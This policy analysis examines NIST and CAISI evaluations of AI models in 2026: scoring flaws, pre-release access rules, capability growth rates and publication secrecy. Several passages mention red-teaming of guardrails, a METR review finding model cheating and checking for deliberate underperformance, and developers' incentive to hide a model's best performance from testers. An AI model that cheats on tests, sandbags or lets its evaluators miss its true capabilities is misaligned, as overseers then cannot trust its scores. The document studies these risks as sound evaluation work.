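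### AITE: narrow questions on hidden images

The road map NIST (2026) published in July offers two ways to take part. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST reports how well leading models perform the task. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others on the same data. For the face tests, a few federal agencies could supply millions of photographs, but no agency holds good test data for everything a large model can do. Asking outsiders for data is sensible, but keeping a test secret then depends partly on the data provider, which presumably has a copy.

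NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not classified. It plans a public leaderboard that lists each model by name with its score and a measure of uncertainty. The program is supposed to grow in four phases from three tests to hundreds, but the road map has no dates.

NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one model. Lower scores are better on all three:

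| Task | Trials | Metric | Model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot images | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or less |
| Genome variant images | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | 0.50 |
| Public safety images | 3,000 | Detection cost function | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1.00 |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Researchers tune them by changing voltages and reading the resulting diagrams. NIST (2026) specifies a test in which a model is given part of a diagram and outputs the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. The metric averages the squared differences between these probabilities and the correct ones. If the correct answer is certainly one dot, assigning one third to each state gives an error of ((1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)²) ÷ 3, or about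 0.22. The listed model did worse than that, but it may still have learned something from the images, because a model that always named one state with full confidence would have an error of about 0.27 even if it was right 60 percent of the time.

The genome test concerns variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference. NIST (2026) shows the model an image of sequencing data with a list of supposed variants and asks whether the whole list is correct. The metric averages the two error rates, so always giving the same answer scores 0.50. The listed model scored 0.56, clearly worse than guessing. This could be because NIST chose difficult regions of the genome, where the obvious reading of an image may often be wrong, or because the model misunderstood the prompt.

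### One false alarm in the public safety test

In the public safety test, the model receives three frames from a scripted video and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether they show a public safety event. If there is an event, the frames come from its start, middle and end. The model therefore doesn't have to find the event in hours of footage, which is much of what makes monitoring cameras difficult.

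NIST (2026) assumes that events occur in 1 percent of cases and sets the cost of a miss at 1 and of a false alarm at 20. It then divides the total by 0.01, the cost of always answering "no":

Cost = (1 × 0.01 × miss rate + 20 × 0.99 × false alarm rate) ÷ 0.01 = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

If 300 of the 3,000 trials show an event, a model that misses 30 of them and raises no false alarms scores 0.10. One false alarm in the other 2,700 trials adds 1,980 ÷ 2,700, or 0.73, which is as much as 220 missed events would add, and brings the total to 0.83. A second brings it to 1.57, which is worse than the 1.00 a model would score by always answering "no".

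Setting the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a miss is strange, because a miss can leave an emergency without a response, whereas a false alarm makes a dispatcher check some pictures. The formula already accounts for the rarity of events, so rarity does not justify the factor of 20. If NIST swapped the two costs, the multiplier would be about 5 instead of 1,980.

Under the published formula, the listed model's score of 0.069 must mean that it raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of events, because even one false alarm would have added at least 0.66. The 95 percent interval is therefore much too narrow. NIST calculates it by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the observed results, so if no false alarms were observed, no resample can contain one. By a standard rule of thumb, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials.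 With nearly 3,000 trials, that is about 0.1 percent, enough to raise the true score to about 2.

### One unnamed model

NIST calls the listed model "Example Model 1" and reveals only that it is open source and came out in fall 2025. It was still the only entry in mid-August 2026, so the leaderboard demonstrated NIST's testing process but provided little information about the current state of AI.

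The FAQ for NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* allows any model that fits the program's interface and meets its criteria, but does not specify whether a closed model could stay on its developer's servers during the test. Moving the model to NIST's servers would raise the usual objections to handing over weights, while keeping it on the developer's would require sending the hidden images outside NIST.

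NIST also warns that AITE scores may not carry over to new data or tasks. It hopes some generalization will become possible once there are many more tests. For now, a hospital choosing a model to read medical scans would learn very little from a good score on a test involving quantum dots.

### NIST GenAI: writers against detectors

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that began in April 2024 and took its last submissions in January 2025. Generator teams received up to 45 topics, each with about 25 news articles, and had their systems write summaries of at most 250 words. Discriminator teams received these summaries mixed with human-written ones and scored each from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). As in TREC, the teams ran their own systems and uploaded the output.

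Of the 172 organizations and individuals that registered, only 14 organizations took part, with six generator teams and 11 discriminator teams. Three generator teams entered the second and last generator round, and six discriminator teams were still taking part in the third discriminator round. The report identifies teams only by codes, whereas FRTE publishes developers' names. NIST ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as baselines. GPT-3.5 couldn't summarize 18 of the 45 topics because the articles exceeded its input limit.

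The main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score human summaries higher than machine ones.

The detectors' results ranged from nearly perfect to far below chance. In the first round, one team's entry had an AUC of 1.00 against GPT-4, while another entry from the same team scored 0.48 against GPT-3.5 because it labeled almost everything as human. Team b3cd9, which NIST (2025) lists as an industry team, entered a single detector in the final round. Its AUC was at least 0.995 against GPT-4 and against at least 25 of the 48 generator entries. Another team's detector had an AUC of 0.008 against one generator, meaning it almost always rated human summaries as more machine-like than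 the generator's.

A generator's score therefore depends heavily on which detectors enter the test. This makes progress much harder to track than in face recognition, where the definition of an error stays the same. The test measures whether a summary looks human-written, not whether it is accurate or useful.

Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors improved from round to round. That may be true, but five teams had dropped out by the last round, and the second test set contained all of the first. Teams also saw their scores after each submission, and one team made 92 of the 161 submissions in the final round, many more than FRTE's limits would allow.

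### The 2026 contest and its sealed containers

Under NIST's (2026) plan for its next text contest, generator and discriminator teams must submit the systems themselves as containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. NIST will run the containers on its own servers, with a hidden test set and no internet connection. This is close to the FRTE procedure.

The plan makes an exception for systems that combine their own software with a large model, allowing them to connect to models that NIST has approved in advance, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. NIST supplies the access credentials during the run and blocks all other connections. Each team must add something substantial of its own, such as a search component, rather than simply forward the test input to one of these models. NIST runs the unmodified models as baselines.

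This arrangement lets NIST include closed models without getting their weights or persuading their developers to enter, but NIST has to send test inputs to the cloud companies that host the models. The plan also requires identical inputs to produce identical outputs "if applicable". The qualification is necessary because a hosted model can give different answers to the same input.

For security reasons, NIST allows only models from American organizations. This excludes open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, even though open-weight models are much easier to put in a container than closed ones.

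The contest adds a third role, the prompter. Prompters write instructions that lead a generator to produce either accurate text or misleading text that people would believe. Discriminators must then predict what share of the public would believe the text. NIST plans to check these predictions against human readers' responses, because there is no other correct answer to compare them with.

NIST has not settled how to define success for generators. Under the plan, a generator should bring a detector's AUC close to 0.5, and a much lower AUC is treated as "over-deception". A later version of the contest page, NIST's *GenAI*, counts any AUC of 0.5 or below as success. The generator that lowered a detector's AUC to 0.008 in the pilot would do badly under the plan and very well under the web page.

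The plan scheduled the first main phase for July 2026. By late October, NIST's program page still listed submissions for the practice round as coming "soon". GPT-5.1, which the plan gives as an example of a base model, was by then several versions old. Companies also have less to gain from entering than they do with FRTE, because NIST forbids participants to use their rankings in advertising.

### ARIA: conversations with people

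Mark Przybocki, chief of NIST's Information Access Division, told GovCIO Media & Research (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*) that for AI systems "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient". NIST's ARIA program therefore examines how an application behaves when people use it.

NIST reports that five organizations gave it access to seven applications in the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals around a user's diet, or plan a trip. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones, as keeping a plot twist secret resembles protecting private information.

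NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, NIST used fixed prompts, 16 in total. Most of the eight meal prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th under various conditions, such as a nut allergy.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its guardrails, the rules about what it should and should not tell the user.
- In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose and then filled in a questionnaire.

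Seven annotators produced 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. Before calibration, 185 annotations recorded a guardrail violation, 445 recorded none, and 111 were undecided. After calibration, NIST counted 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Leaving out the undecided cases, the violation rate was 29 percent before calibration and 18 percent after. The two sets may cover different conversations, but a measurement that depends this much on annotators' judgment needs careful calibration.

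NIST combined the answers with a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (2025) defines formally. Individual answers form the lowest branches, and each higher score summarizes those below it. NIST published three examples on a risk scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

| | Travel, application A | Television, application B | Meals, application C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
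| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Combined | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For application C, the annotators' five scores for model testing were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. The red teaming score is the average of 3.74 from the annotators and 3.05 from the testers. In all three examples, the combined score equals the highest of the three levels.

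Using the highest score makes sense because a dangerous failure in one kind of use should not disappear into an average. But as a result, application C's combined score comes entirely from eight fixed prompts, the part of ARIA most like an ordinary benchmark, and the conversations with human testers have no effect on it.

The scores have no error margins, which NIST intends to add in future work. NIST warns against comparing the three columns because each covers a different application and task. The pilot showed that NIST could collect and combine this kind of evidence, but readers cannot tell from the published examples which application was best.

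### What each program kept from the older tests

| | AITE | GenAI (2026 plan) | ARIA pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system runs | NIST's test environment | NIST's servers, with calls to approved models | Behind an interface that NIST can query |
| Test items | Hidden | Hidden | Published prompts and testers' own questions |
| Source of correct answers | Expert-checked or human labels | Known authorship; readers' beliefs | Judgments of annotators and testers |
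| Systems tested | One by mid-August 2026 | None by late October 2026 | Seven |

Of NIST's attempts, AITE keeps the most of FRTE's methods. It can use hidden data and simple scoring because its questions have short answers that experts can check in advance. Limiting the test to such questions leaves out most of what people use large models for, such as writing, programming and long conversations. Adding hundreds of similar tests would cover more subjects but not necessarily more kinds of work.

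GenAI's container rules give NIST much of the control over software that it has in FRTE, at least for the parts that participants write themselves. NIST does not control the closed models inside participants' systems, and the contest focuses more on deception and detection than on general ability.

ARIA comes closest to ordinary use, but it has no fixed set of hidden questions and is harder to repeat. Its human testers can invent new questions, which makes memorized answers less useful but also means that no two applications face quite the same test. ARIA's annotators covered 508 conversations across seven applications, whereas in its 2018 face study NIST ran almost 486,000 searches on a single algorithm without anyone having to judge the results one by one. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which explains how to plan evaluations of this kind. If other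 organizations use it, they could test many more applications than NIST can, but NIST would no longer be the common evaluator.

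## Access before release and the time left for testing

NIST's three new programs mostly test systems that are already public or that their makers chose to enter. CAISI gets some models before release, under agreements with the companies that build them. What it can learn in that time depends on what the agreements allow and how many days they leave for testing.

### What developers have agreed to

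The American institute's first agreements were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST, they covered access to models before and after release, and joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. UK AISI also gets models by agreement with their developers. The American institute planned to work closely with UK AISI on suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

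In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier partnerships had already been renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models. That is about two a month over the 20 months since the first agreements. The announcement does not name the models or give the length of any evaluation, and because several can run at once, the average is a poor guide to how long each one takes.

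CAISI's access goes beyond an ordinary customer account. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments and assessment after release. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The announcement does not mention handing over model weights.

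The Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's site.

The European Commission no longer depends entirely on developers' consent to evaluate their models. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Two months earlier, the Commission still needed an agreement with Anthropic to get access to the company's Mythos model, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports.

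### The 30-day window

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and its skill at hacking alarmed governments. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second way for the government to get access to closed models. The order directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release such a model "to other trusted partners".

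The order counts the access period of up to 30 days back from a model's release to partners, although PPC Land describes it as 30 days before public release. If a developer gives partners a model some weeks before the public, the government may have it for more than 30 days before public release. It may also have fewer, because the order sets only an upper limit.

An earlier draft of the order, which the White House rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days of access before release, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials whom the agencies in charge must consult, but it does not give NIST any of the 30 days for its own tests. The benchmarks concern cyberattacks, so even a full month of access might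 produce no measurement of how well a model writes, translates or reasons about medicine.

The agencies finished the detailed framework on time, and the government has kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 of them, totaling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). They include a seven-page framework dated July 31. One of the exemptions the government cited for that document protects classified information, which appears to conflict with Constantin's report that the framework was unclassified.

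The list of participants is also secret. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could limit what UK AISI gets to test.

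Private evaluators accept secrecy too, but some are more open about it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see where the gaps are, whereas NIST's announcement of the 40 evaluations gives only the number.

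### Whether a developer can refuse

Formally, any American developer can refuse pre-release testing, since the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A Lawfare analysis of voluntary testing argues that companies still have a reason to agree, because none wants to be known for skipping a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. It suggests that they might accept testing two or three weeks before general release.

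*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the program is voluntary "in name only". On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". By July 8, the administration had approved a broad launch.

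The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but these events support its view that companies now have something to fear. They don't show that the government punishes companies for refusing a test, because neither company is reported to have refused one and both events took place before the framework was finished. The think tank also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

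The threat of a delayed release changes the developer's incentives. A face recognition company that did well in FRTE could advertise its score. But a language model that scores well on a classified hacking test may become a covered model and reach the market later, which gives its developer a reason to want testers to miss its best performance. Evaluators who depend on the developer for settings, scaffolding and a version without safeguards would have trouble noticing if the developer had given them something weaker than its best.

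### How long an evaluation takes

An agency that wants to test how well new models repair large computer programs has to define the task, write test items and check the answers. It usually also needs people to attempt the items to learn how hard they are. Then it arranges access, tries out prompts and settings, runs the test, grades the output, calculates the uncertainty, agrees with the developer on what it may publish, and writes the report.

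NIST has not published a timetable of this kind for CAISI. Other cases give an idea of how long individual stages can take:

| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms of access | White House framework, June 2 to July 31, 2026 | 59 days |
| Timing people on new items | 50 tasks of 32 hours, two people each (an estimate) | 3,200 hours of work |
| Collecting systems over several rounds | NIST GenAI pilot, April 2024 to January 2025 | About nine months |
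| Grading by people | A typical TREC track, with six assessors | Two to four weeks |
| Waiting for approval of a broad launch | GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8, 2026 | 12 days |
| Publishing a first score | AITE's example model, from its release to August 2026 | Eight to eleven months |

The cases come from different programs, so adding them up would give a meaningless total. The last one also overstates the delay, because AITE did not exist until July 2026. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing people on existing tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. That is four weeks of full-time work for twenty specialists, not counting the time needed to write the tasks.

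Only the stages that need the model have to fit into the 30 days. An agency with finished test items, a signed agreement and an automatic grader could spend most of the window running and repeating the test. One that relied on human grading at TREC's pace would spend between half and nearly all of the window on grading alone. An agency that first saw the need for a new test when the model arrived would be unable to build and run it in time.

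Developers leave little time between models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, then released Fable 5 in June, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so the gaps were only two to three months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than five months. The GenAI pilot, a contest, collected entries for nine months, which is longer than the time between Mythos and Fable 5.2.

### How far models move in the meantime

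Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people with relevant expertise, not how long the model works on it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

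With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of:

growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Time between test and result | Equivalent | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Longest access under the order | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 90 days | Longest access under the rejected draft | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| Four months | Minimum gap between a developer's FRTE entries | 2.2-fold | 58 hours |
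| 12 months | A yearly cycle like TREC's | 10-fold | 272 hours |

If NIST tests a model in January, the score is still correct in December for anyone who still uses that model, even if its rivals have improved. But a yearly report on what the best models can do would be badly out of date by the time the next one appeared. Its readers would think the best models could handle jobs of about three working days when they could handle jobs of nearly seven working weeks. A 30-day delay does much less harm, because most readers would not notice the resulting 1.2-fold difference in job length.

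New test items become easier for models at the same speed. At this pace, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 32 hours in only about 27 days. By the time the 20 specialists had finished timing each other on the 32-hour tasks, the best model would be solving about half of them. That level of difficulty is good for comparing models, but the finished test would never be too hard for the best model.

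### What the time horizon leaves out

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, accounted for METR having only rough estimates of human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error either way would put yearly growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. The error could be larger if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

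The horizons themselves, including the "27 hours" in the table, are much less certain than the growth rates beside them. According to ErnestScribbler, if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon also doesn't mean that the model is ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 models on 228 tasks with item response theory (IRT), which estimates models' ability and tasks' difficulty together. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although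 both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, so equal multiples are more comparable at today's horizons, if the pattern continues for tasks that take several days.

The largest gap is in the kinds of work covered, because METR's tasks mostly involve software. The research organization Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of capability, but its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. A government test of how well models summarize documents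 or advise patients might go out of date more slowly than a programming test, and applying the 3.6 months to it would require evidence.

Most users also need a success rate far above 50 percent. An agency deciding whether to let a model process benefit claims would care about the length of task the model completes 99 percent of the time, which is much shorter than the length it completes half the time.

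### Preparing tests in advance

An evaluator can save the most time by having a test suite ready before the model arrives, as NIST does in FRTE. But a suite for general-purpose models can become too easy within a year or two. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build new ones as models improved.

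Building a harder suite at the start would have been difficult for METR. For a suite to stay hard for a year at the current rate of progress, some of its tasks would have to take people about 270 hours. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take 27,000 hours, which is more than 13 years of full-time work for one person. An evaluator could skip the human attempts and estimate difficulty from expert opinion, but would then know much less about what a score meant. It would take less work to add some harder items every few months and keep enough old ones to compare new models with their predecessors. The evaluator would also have to replace items that had passed through developers' servers too often.

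### What automation can take over

CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks shows that the agency expects software to run and grade many tests. Language models can also help review a model's reasoning, and METR used an AI system this way when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which required the developer's cooperation and could not have been replaced by software.

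Models are much less useful for deciding what to test. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models are improving quickly, so this result may not last, but in late 2026 people still do the slowest part of the work, which is inventing good tasks and checking that they measure the right thing. Automated grading also has a weakness with the best systems, as the experiments with TREC showed.

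### Testing after release

The agreements let CAISI continue testing a model after its release. Testing then is often better for measuring performance than testing before release, because the evaluator can test the product that customers use, with its filters on, and give every company the same amount of time. If a flagship model stays current for four months, a result that appears 30 days after release is useful for the remaining three months.

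It also suits a continuously updated public table like FRTE's. The developer of a closed model may change or withdraw it, so NIST would need to retest the service periodically, date every score, and mark any scores it could no longer reproduce.

For dangerous capabilities, testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. If a model can break into hospital networks, the government wants to know before criminals can use it. The case for early access is therefore much stronger for the NSA's purposes than for a public comparison of models. NIST could do most of that comparison without the 30 days of early access.

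### Testing a family of models

Developers often release several versions of a model in quick succession. An evaluator could run the full test on the first version and a small sample of the same items on each later one, then repeat the full test only if results on the sample changed clearly.

Detecting a small difference between two versions of a model takes a fairly large sample of questions. If each version scores around 75 percent on a separate sample of 200 questions, a difference of up to about 8 percentage points could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, that margin falls to less than 3 points. Giving both versions the same questions helps, because luck in the choice of questions then affects both scores. When DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash in October, its ARC-AGI-2 score rose by 5.2 points, or only about six more puzzles solved out of 120. A short retest could not reliably distinguish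 a change of that size from ordinary variation.

Versions with the same name can also differ in ways that matter to users. Fable 5's science score, for example, depended heavily on how testers counted refused prompts. An evaluator who tested a model family only in its unfiltered form would miss this. The evaluator should therefore also run the short sample on the public service each time the developer changes the model or the filters around it. This would still require the developer to announce those changes, or the evaluator to run the sample on a fixed schedule to catch them.

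## Neutrality and publication: why results were trusted and what now puts that in doubt

NIST runs face recognition tests on photographs that only it holds, so nobody else can rerun the tests, and anyone who uses the results is trusting the agency. Face recognition companies, including those near the bottom, have accepted its rankings for more than twenty years.

### How the older tests earned trust

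NIST sells no face recognition software and no search engine, so it loses nothing when a particular company wins. It also cannot punish a company for a bad score. The agencies that supported the tests did have interests of their own. DARPA and the intelligence agencies paid for much of TREC, and the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied photographs for the face recognition tests. But these agencies were customers, so they wanted to know which product worked, whoever made it.

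NIST's treatment of foreign companies is good evidence of its neutrality. In the 2018 face study, SIAT-1, an algorithm from a research institute in Shenzhen, missed fewer people than Microsoft's algorithm at the strict threshold, and NIST published the result. Japan's NEC has since used its NIST scores as an American company would.

NIST's procedures also limited its discretion. It published the interface, time limits and error measures before developers submitted any software, so it could not choose rules to favor anyone after seeing the scores. Every entrant in a track was tested on the same photographs, and NIST published every result under the developer's name. Because the public report updated automatically, officials had little chance to hold back an embarrassing result.

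Vendors got a free test that customers believed, and a small company with a good algorithm could rank above Microsoft. Researchers got shared data and a common scoring method, which many used in published papers. Before spending money, government buyers could compare error rates on the kinds of photographs their agencies handled. Vendors entered the test because buyers read the results, and buyers read them because most of the serious vendors took part.

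Advertising could have undermined NIST's neutrality. If customers mistook a high rank for government approval, NIST would share the blame when the product failed and would have a reason to judge the next version leniently. FRTE guards against this by requiring a disclaimer in advertisements. Buyers can also check the advertisements against the public table, which shows any error rates a company leaves out.

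### CAISI's leadership and reporting lines in 2026

CAISI is part of NIST, but it has few of these protections. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead it, then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being brought on board at the time, and that a department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

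The department could reasonably have objected to Burns because CAISI tests the models of both of Burns's former employers, but it did not raise that objection. If Transformer's account is right, the administration rejected Burns partly because it disliked one of those companies.

Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a department official described the appointment as interim from the outset. The department's April statement to Mitchell called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention an interim term. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks. They had not done so by November 8, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried.

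By then the White House was taking more direct control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on October 12 that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is hard to judge from outside because there may be no document specifying who can overrule CAISI's scientists.

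Developers also have to consider what the Commerce Department might do. NIST still does not regulate anyone, but Commerce, its parent department, used export controls against Anthropic on June 12. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the company's model days before, and that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Even so, a developer deciding how much to show CAISI cannot be sure that the next evaluation will have as little influence.

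### What CAISI published after the June order

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9 that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the government implemented the June 2 executive order, and internal testing would continue.

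At least two assessments came out afterwards:

| Model | Evaluator | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | CAISI | Completed July 8 | 21 pages on general capabilities, hacking, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | UK AISI and CAISI | July 23, updated August 12 | Hacking only: 41 exploit tasks and ten attacks on a simulated company network |

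CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so the published version must have been finished more than five weeks after the reported halt. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared eleven days before the White House announced on August 3 that its new testing framework was finished, which suggests that officials allowed exceptions to the pause rather than ending it. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". If so, it stopped after these two assessments, not in June.

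Both of these models are Chinese, but Gizmodo's account doesn't limit the halt to American models. CAISI's reports before June were often about Chinese models too, including NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that CAISI carried out in November 2025. The pattern after June could therefore reflect an exemption for Chinese models, case-by-case approval, or CAISI's existing practice of often evaluating Chinese models.

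The halt did not cover all scores for American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes results on nine capability tests for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But no assessment devoted to an American model has appeared since June.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly also stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation reported censorship, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on it. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study such censorship and propaganda and publish "as appropriate".

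### The dispute over secrecy

The case for secrecy is that criminals can learn from a detailed report which model writes the best attack code and which safeguards are easiest to get around, and developers can find clues about the test. According to Gizmodo, the June directive came amid fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The executive order classifies the hacking benchmarks and, as Budd (2026) notes, lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

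CAISI's own July publication weakens the case for keeping everything secret. In it, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled, refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. CAISI also published Mythos Preview's score for the same sort of work, 57.2 percent, the highest of the models listed. If officials considered those results safe to publish, it is hard to see the danger in publishing an American model's score on school mathematics. They may have wanted to warn the public about Chinese models while letting American companies fix their weaknesses quietly, which would be a sensible way to handle security flaws but not to compare models.

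The government has also kept its testing rules secret. When the White House finished its framework in August, it did not disclose the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It later withheld the key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Some developers had seen a draft. Researchers and buyers could read the same rules as the vendors in FRTE, but under this framework they cannot tell what passing would mean.

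Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 26 to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supports the NSA's role and accepts that some material must stay classified, but he argues that published findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His argument supports openness but only partly supports neutrality, since he values CAISI's reports as a tool for competing with China.

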